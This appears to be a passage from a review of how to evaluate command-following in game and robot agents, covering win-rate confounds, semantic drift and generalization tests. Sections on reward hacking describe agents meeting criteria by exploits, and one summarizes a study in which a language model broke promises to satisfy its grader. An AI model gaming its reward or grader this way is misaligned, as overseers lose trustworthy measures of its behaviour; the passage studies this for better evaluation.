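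### Why a high win rate is poor evidence of obedience

*Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a language model to tell an agent which army units to build in MiniRTS. It describes a competent agent as one that follows these commands, builds the right units and so wins more often. But a higher win rate doesn't show that an agent followed its commands, because it can have other causes. In that study, the agent that received commands started from RED's trained network, while ROMA, which received none, learned from scratch. The first agent could have won more games than ROMA because of this head start alone.

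The MicroRTS study has a fairer comparison. Leenders and colleagues trained a second agent without commands, which they call flat, with the same basic network, the same amount of play and the same training opponents. They also tested the command-trained agent without its strategist, using one set of commands per opponent, chosen in separate games and held throughout. These are the win rates against the four strongest opponents, leaving out draws, with 100 games for each figure:

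| Opponent | Flat agent | With strategist | With fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TMA | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| agent_sota | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| obiBotKenobi | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The strategist did not beat fixed commands by a statistically significant margin against any of the twelve opponents, as the last column shows. This contradicts the impression from the first two columns that the agent wins by switching strategy to suit its opponent. Using GROW with LIGHT against every opponent scored 0.921 on average, compared with 0.954 for using the best set of commands against each one. This small advantage disappeared when the researchers chose the sets in one half of the games and scored them in the other half.

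OFFENSE and HARASS have no effect on this agent, but the win rates also don't show this, because the strategist hardly ever used them. The agent probably wins more partly because it sticks to light soldiers. The flat agent built mostly ranged soldiers against obiBotKenobi and agent_sota, and the command-trained agent also did badly when told to build mostly ranged soldiers. But each column comes from a single training run, so luck in training could explain some of the difference.

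Comparing win rates between commands can mislead as well. Suppose a strategist orders ATTACK mostly when the agent is ahead and DEFEND mostly when it is behind, and an obedient agent gets these invented results:

| Position when ordered | Wins under ATTACK | Wins under DEFEND |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Behind | 2 of 10 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

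ATTACK appears to raise the chance of winning by 38 percentage points, although it lowers it by 10 points in both positions. The strategist in MicroRTS avoids part of this problem by keeping separate records for different stages of the game and for armies that are behind, even or ahead. It still has to divide each result among all the commands used in the game, and it does so by how long each was in force. If one set of commands was in force for 900 ticks of a won game and another for 100, they get 0.9 and 0.1 of a win. Leenders and colleagues state that this method does not identify the effect of each command. To measure that, an evaluator has to issue different commands in the same positions.

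Winning can distort the success rate too, because the rate leaves out windows that a quick win cuts short. Suppose an agent wins 60 of 100 games before the window ends, and meets the criterion in 20 of the 40 longer games. Its success rate is 50%, based only on the games in which it had more trouble. If further training makes the agent win faster, the rate can change even if it follows commands exactly as before. Measuring behaviour over a short period that nearly every game reaches reduces this problem.

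### Whether an agent should obey a losing order

*Grounded Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent should follow a command even when disobeying it would win the game. In the paper's example, only a few enemies are left and attacking would win, but the agent should retreat if the commander orders it to. The commander may care about something other than winning, such as testing whether a retreat works, or the order may be part of a plan that the agent can't see. For example, dragons are expensive in MiniRTS, and players who build them early usually lose. One student had RED build several guard towers first, which held off the early attacks, and then won with dragons. An agent that refused to build dragons because players who do so usually lose would have blocked this plan. The researchers accept that full obedience is debatable for robots in general, but consider it harmless in a video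 game.

Gao and colleagues take the opposite view. Their agents play alongside people who want to win, and those people strongly disliked teammates that followed commands at random. The human players didn't obey every command either. They responded to 73% to 79% of those sent by the selecting agent, but only 36% to 41% of those from the random one.

Whether an agent should follow a bad command depends mostly on who bears the loss and what they want from the game. A tester who orders a bad strategy learns nothing about it if the agent quietly plays a better one, but a teammate who gives a bad order by mistake in a competitive match may be glad that the agent didn't follow it. Either way, the agent should record or announce its refusals so that the player and the evaluator can distinguish them from failures.

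### Showing both results as a curve

A single agent gives one success rate and one win rate, which don't show whether better obedience would have cost many games. A curve does. The designer trains several versions with different weights on following, or different minimum success rates, and tests them all with the same commands and opponents. In this invented example, the reference is how often each agent goes to the same places under a different command:

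| Weight on following | Commands completed | Reference | Response | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 50% |
| 4 | 68% | 54% | 14 points | 54% |
| 16 | 82% | 52% | 30 points | 50% |
| 64 | 97% | 50% | 47 points | 20% |

Plotting games won against the response is better than plotting them against completion, because the agent with weight 0 completes 55% of its commands without following any. That agent is a poor choice whether the designer wants obedience or wins, since the agent with weight 4 does better on both. Raising the weight from 4 to 16 adds 16 points of response and reduces wins by 4 per 100 games, while raising it from 16 to 64 adds 17 points and reduces wins by 30.

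The curve also provides a minimum standard for other agents. A designer could pick the weight-4 or the weight-64 agent at random before each game. Using the weight-64 agent in about 48% of games would give an average response of 30 points and a win rate of about 38%. A new agent with the same response should win more often than that; otherwise, the random mixture would be at least as good.

The commands need to come from a fixed list or a random draw, because a strategist that reacts to the game would issue different commands to each agent. Separate curves for helpful, random and harmful commands also help, because an obedient agent should lose more games under harmful commands, and an average over all three kinds would hide this. Each point should include several training runs.

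Researchers should also state how they count draws, since the rule can shift the curve by several points. Hu and colleagues' best network won 57.9% of all its games, but its score is 63.8% if a draw counts as half a win and 65.5% if draws are left out.

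## Scores that fail after training or in new conditions

A success rate that was accurate when first measured can be misleading a few months later. The designer may have started to reward the behaviour it is based on, or people may be using the agent with opponents, maps or commands that the test did not include.

### Rewarding the criterion

An agent that earns points for meeting a criterion tends to learn the easiest way to meet it. This is a form of reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The agent is often optimising the objective exactly as the designer wrote it, so reward hacking doesn't require a bug.

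The HARASS command in MicroRTS requires a worker in the opponent's half for 40 checks in a row. Leenders and colleagues give the agent 12 points for meeting this criterion and deduct 8 for a timeout. Suppose each window allows one attempt. A worker that stands just across the halfway line might survive 40 checks in 95% of windows, for an average of 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 8 = 11 points. A worker that attacks the opponent's workers might survive in only 50%, for an average of 2 points. The reward for following the command therefore favours standing near the halfway line over attacking. The agent also gets 0.6 points for each attack on an enemy, but this reward is the same under every command, so it doesn't teach the agent to attack more under HARASS.

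Leenders and colleagues don't report a parked worker, and in their controlled test the agent sent no more workers forward with the order than without it. They did block some other exploits. After a success, the agent can't earn another success reward for the same command for 120 ticks. Progress towards a barracks earns a reward only the first time the agent reaches each stage in a window, so the agent can't collect rewards by repeatedly saving and spending resources.

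Huang and colleagues found that *StarCraft II* agents rewarded for a small edit distance built the common units in the build order and skipped the ones the strategy depended on.

### Measuring something the reward leaves out

The remedy is to score the agent with a quantity that has never been part of its reward. For HARASS, this could be the amount of resources the opponent collects in the 300 ticks after the order. In this invented example, an evaluator plays on from the same positions with three agents:

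| Command and behaviour | Criterion met | Workers in opponent's half | Resources the opponent collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECON_ONLY, workers at home | 10% | 2% | 30 |
| HARASS, one parked worker | 95% | 20% | 30 |
| HARASS, one raiding worker | 50% | 12% | 21 |

The parked worker scores higher than the raider on success rate. It also scores higher on response if the evaluator measures response by worker position, because it raises the share in the opponent's half by 18 percentage points. Only the opponent's income shows which agent harassed the opponent.

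Leenders and colleagues don't report such a measure for HARASS. One behaviour score in their controlled test combines the share of workers in the opponent's half with the share attacking, but the training rewards both forward workers and attacks. Even so, HARASS changed this score by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their proposal to train on paired comparisons would still need a held-out measure, because the paired difference would also become a training target, and parking a worker would increase it. You et al. similarly point out that two driving routes can differ greatly while both violate their instructions, so they want training to encourage the correct choice and not just any difference.

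A held-out measure also becomes part of the training if the designer uses it to pick the best of ten trained versions, or adjusts the reward until the held-out score improves. Keeping a second held-out measure in reserve helps. Scoring with a more exact version of the training measure is only a partial solution. Zhan and colleagues trained with a learned approximation of their labelling functions and scored with the exact functions, which catches errors in the approximation but not in the functions themselves.

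### When success and wrong choices rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained robot policies with Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images and the instruction whether the robot succeeded. The robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. As a held-out measure, the researchers then checked the simulator's record of which drawer had moved, which Robometer never receives. Each policy was trained for a single task, so the experiment did not test switching between commands.

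Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the researchers used the simulator's completion signal as the reward instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On a physical robot, training with Robometer also raised wrong-drawer failures, from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

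Robometer scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures are easy to recognise because the robot achieves little. It scores a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

The training method penalises departures from the starting policy π₀. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty gives each attempt τ a probability

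π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp( r(τ)/β ),

where r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% fail in other ways, and that high scores double the weight of the first two groups. The new shares are 34/131 = 26%, 28/131 = 21% and 69/131 = 53%. Wrong choices increase along with successes because both replace attempts that achieved little.

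Luo and colleagues fixed the reward by redrawing the images so that every object not named in the instruction is back in its original place, which means the robot gets no credit for moving it. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. Before using a video judge to train a game agent, a designer could check how the judge scores games in which the agent competently carries out a different command from the one it was given. If those games score well above the agent's other failures, training will probably make such games more common.

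Language models may also learn to do whatever their grader rewards, which looks the same as following the user as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) separates the two by training two copies of a model on different invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. With a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the first copy broke the promise in 87% of cases and the second in 9%. With an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it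 believed the grader rewarded. This is a response test in which the researchers change the model's belief about the grader instead of the command.

### When words change their meaning

The words in a command can also gradually depart from their ordinary meaning, which is called semantic drift. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* studied this in MiniRTS with two networks, an instructor that picks one of 500 common sentences from human games and an executor that acts on it. Both were first trained to imitate people. They were then trained together by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The reward did not depend on whether "build a spearman" produced a spearman.

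The paper first analyses a much simpler game. The instructor sees a shape that determines whether the red or the blue button is correct, and tells the executor which one to push. Let x be the chance that the instructor names the correct button and y the chance that the executor pushes the named one. The pair's expected reward is

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y),

because two mistakes cancel out. Training raises x if y is above one half and lowers it otherwise, and x affects y in the same way. The paper proves that both fall to 0 if x + y is below 1 at the start. With x = 0.3 and y = 0.6, for example, the executor starts out pushing the named button more often than not, but the pair ends up with an instructor that always names the wrong button and an executor that always pushes the other one. They earn the full reward of 1, just like a pair that uses the words correctly. No win rate could tell the two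 pairs apart.

Multitask training adds a second game in which each shape calls for the opposite button. Each game has its own instructor, but the two games share an executor. If both instructors start with the same habits, their opposite effects on the executor cancel out. The executor's initial understanding then determines the outcome, and the paper proves that if y starts above one half, it never falls below one half. The proof covers only these very simple players.

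In MiniRTS, the researchers created the extra tasks by changing how well each type of soldier fights the others. They measured drift in two ways. The first was to replace the executor's instructor with one trained only to imitate people, which therefore uses words as people do. These are win rates against scripted opponents under the original rules:

| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With the imitating instructor | Difference |
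|---|---|---|---|
| One game | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 points |
| Three games | 76.5% | 60.7% | 15.8 points |
| One game, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% | 27.7 points |
| Three games, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% | 23.4 points |

The multitask executor, trained on three games, lost 15.8 points after the swap, while a single-game executor trained three times as long lost 27.7. This comparison is fairer than the one with the shorter-trained single-game executor, which lost 17.3 points but had played only about a third as many games in total as the multitask executor. The longer-trained single-game executor won more often than the multitask executor with its own instructor (86.9% against 76.5%), so choosing by that win rate alone would have favored the executor that depended more on its instructor.

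The differences overstate drift because the imitating instructor also chooses worse strategies. An executor that understood that instructor perfectly would probably still win less often.

For the second, more direct measure, the researchers gave each executor randomly chosen instructions to build a named unit and recorded which unit it trained. For each named unit, they calculated the probability that the executor trained a different one, then added these probabilities together. The total was 2.98 for the single-game executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. If the table covers all six unit types, these executors trained a different unit about 50% and 33% of the time on average. The comparison covers the two executors only after reinforcement learning, so some of these errors may date from the imitation stage.

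The meaning of "swordman" shifted the most, towards spearman. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an executor that built them when told to build swordmen won more often. Such an agent can respond strongly to its commands and still fail a test of whether it built what it was told to build.

Later work suggests ways to limit drift. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that keeping the listener fixed while the speaker learns largely prevents it, although the speaker can still exploit the listener's quirks. For a game agent, this would mean training the executor first and then changing only the strategist. Leenders and colleagues train both together, but they give the executor a separate reward for meeting each command's criterion. This reward encourages the executor to keep HEAVY tied to heavy soldiers, though a poorly chosen criterion could still teach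 it the wrong meaning for a command.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They prove that training on a fixed set of examples puts an upper limit on how far the writing can drift from human language, but rewarding only correct answers does not. They also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They don't establish how large the loss is, and it could be very small for some tasks. They study a single model rather than an instructor and an executor, but MiniRTS training also rewards only the outcome.

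### Matching the test to the claim

A success rate from familiar games supports only a claim about similar games. Each broader claim needs its own test, with something left out of training:

| Claim | What to leave out of training | What to keep familiar |
|---|---|---|
| It follows commands against new opponents | Some opponents | Maps and commands |
| It follows commands on new maps | Some maps | Opponents and commands |
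| It can combine commands in new ways | Some combinations, though not the single commands in them | Opponents and maps |
| It can change strategy during a game | Changes of command, or changes at certain times | Opponents, maps and commands |

If an evaluator changes the opponent and the map together, they can't tell from a lower score which change caused the drop. Both tests should also use the same fixed list of commands.

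### New opponents and new maps

The controlled test in MicroRTS included one opponent from training, coacAI, and two that the agent had never faced, droplet and obiBotKenobi. Scores changed against the new opponents, but neither change below is evidence that the agent followed orders more or less closely. The agent met the criteria for HEAVY and RANGED in all 16 games against coacAI but in only 17 of 27 (63%) against the new opponents. The rate fell because games ended early, and the agent still produced only the type of soldier it was ordered to produce. For OFFENSE, the rate rose from 0 of 8 games to 3 of 15, although the order had no measurable effect on the army's position.

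On a new map, the criterion can fail as well as the agent. Leenders and colleagues define the opponent's half of the map by horizontal position, which would make no sense on a map with one base above the other. A worker would also take longer to cross a larger map, leaving less time before the HARASS deadline. An evaluator should adjust such rules before the test and check that a scripted player can still meet them.

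An agent may also play so badly on a new map that its success rate is a poor measure of obedience. The neural network agent_sota, one of the opponents in the study, had trained on a single map. It lost every game on two other maps of the same size with the bases in different places, even against a bot that acts mostly at random. Leenders and colleagues tested their own agent only on a map it had trained on, so they did not measure how well it follows commands on new maps.

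There are measured drops for robots. Guo and colleagues repeated their test of detailed instructions with new textures, backgrounds and lighting, while the objects and their positions stayed the same:

| System and measure | Familiar appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5: end state reached | 79.3% | 68.5% |
| π0.5: end state and all conditions | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| OpenWAM: end state reached | 70.0% | 59.1% |
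| OpenWAM: end state and all conditions | 34.0% | 19.3% |

Dividing the second figure by the first shows roughly how often a robot that finished the job had also done it as instructed. For π0.5 this share fell only from 66% to 62%, so most of its loss came from failing to finish. For OpenWAM it fell from 49% to 33%. Despite its small average decline, π0.5 did far worse on one task, pressing buttons in a given order. It reached the end state in 80.6% of episodes, down from 92.6%, but satisfied the full instruction in only 17.6%, down from 62.0%. Similarly, an agent could keep winning on a new map but stop following the build order it was given.

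### New combinations of commands

An agent may follow the commands HEAVY and HARASS separately but fail when it receives both. To test this, the designer has to withhold some combinations from training. Leenders and colleagues trained on 256 randomly generated command schedules, each with one to five sets of commands. If the schedules averaged three sets each, they contained about 768 random draws from 192 possible combinations, which would include about 98% of them. This coverage is good for training but leaves almost no new combinations to test. The controlled test also changed only one command at a time.

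Success with single styles is weaker evidence about combinations when an agent has had little practice with combinations in training. Two agents from Capobianco and colleagues differ in this way. Their *Horizon Forbidden West* agent has 18 styles, but most training episodes activate only one, because many styles are incompatible and drawing them independently gave poor results. For the racing game *Gran Turismo*, the researchers draw the styles independently, so the agent practises combinations throughout training.

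A designer could withhold 20 of the 192 MicroRTS combinations from training while keeping each of the 16 commands in many others. The test would compare the joint success rate on the withheld combinations with the rate on similar ones from training. Some commands are harder to carry out together, so it helps to train a second agent on all 192 combinations and measure its success on the same 20.

### Changing the command during play

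The largest measured drops come from changing a robot's instruction after it has started moving. *DeRail* (2026) tested five robot policies that had already mastered both the old and the new task. At the switch, the researchers discarded any movements the robot had already planned, so that these could not carry over. The table shows how often the robots completed the new task in the simulated LIBERO scenes, by the step at which the instruction changed:

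| Policy | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

In a second set of tasks, based on the CALVIN benchmark, all five policies succeeded in less than 1% of episodes when the change came between steps 21 and 27. The robots often kept moving towards the old target or started a task that nobody had requested.

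A later switch may also leave the robot in a more awkward position, but this can't explain the whole drop. *DeRail* tried a correction that needs no further training. It asks the same network what it would do under the instruction for each competing task nearby, and pushes the robot's movement away from those answers:

a_new + λ Σₕ (a_new − aₕ)/dₕ.

Here a_new is the movement the network proposes for the new instruction, aₕ is the one it proposes for competing task h, dₕ measures how far the robot is from the usual path for that task, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. In the CALVIN tasks with a switch between steps 15 and 21, this adjustment raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6%, so at least 54.6% of the situations were solvable. The network's proposed movements still depended on the instruction, but too weakly to redirect the robot. A test that only checked whether the next movement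 changed would have detected a response to the instruction, even though the robot almost never completed the new task without the adjustment.

The game results are better. In the MicroRTS test, the agent was told to build light soldiers at the start of each game and switched completely to heavy or ranged ones when the command changed. It had practised such changes in training, and the part of the network that picks the soldier type takes only the command as input, so little could interfere with the switch. The agent for *Horizon Forbidden West* is a stricter test because it had not practised changing style within an episode, yet it switched weapons quickly. However, both changes are quick to make. A *StarCraft* player who has spent eight minutes on ground troops needs new buildings before producing any aircraft, and neither study tests a change of that size.

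To test a mid-game change of strategy, an evaluator can issue the new command at several points, such as two, five and eight minutes into the game, and plot the success rate against the time of the switch. The criterion should count only what the agent orders after the switch, and the deadline should leave time to construct the buildings it still needs. A scripted player that takes over from the same positions can show how much of the new strategy was still possible.
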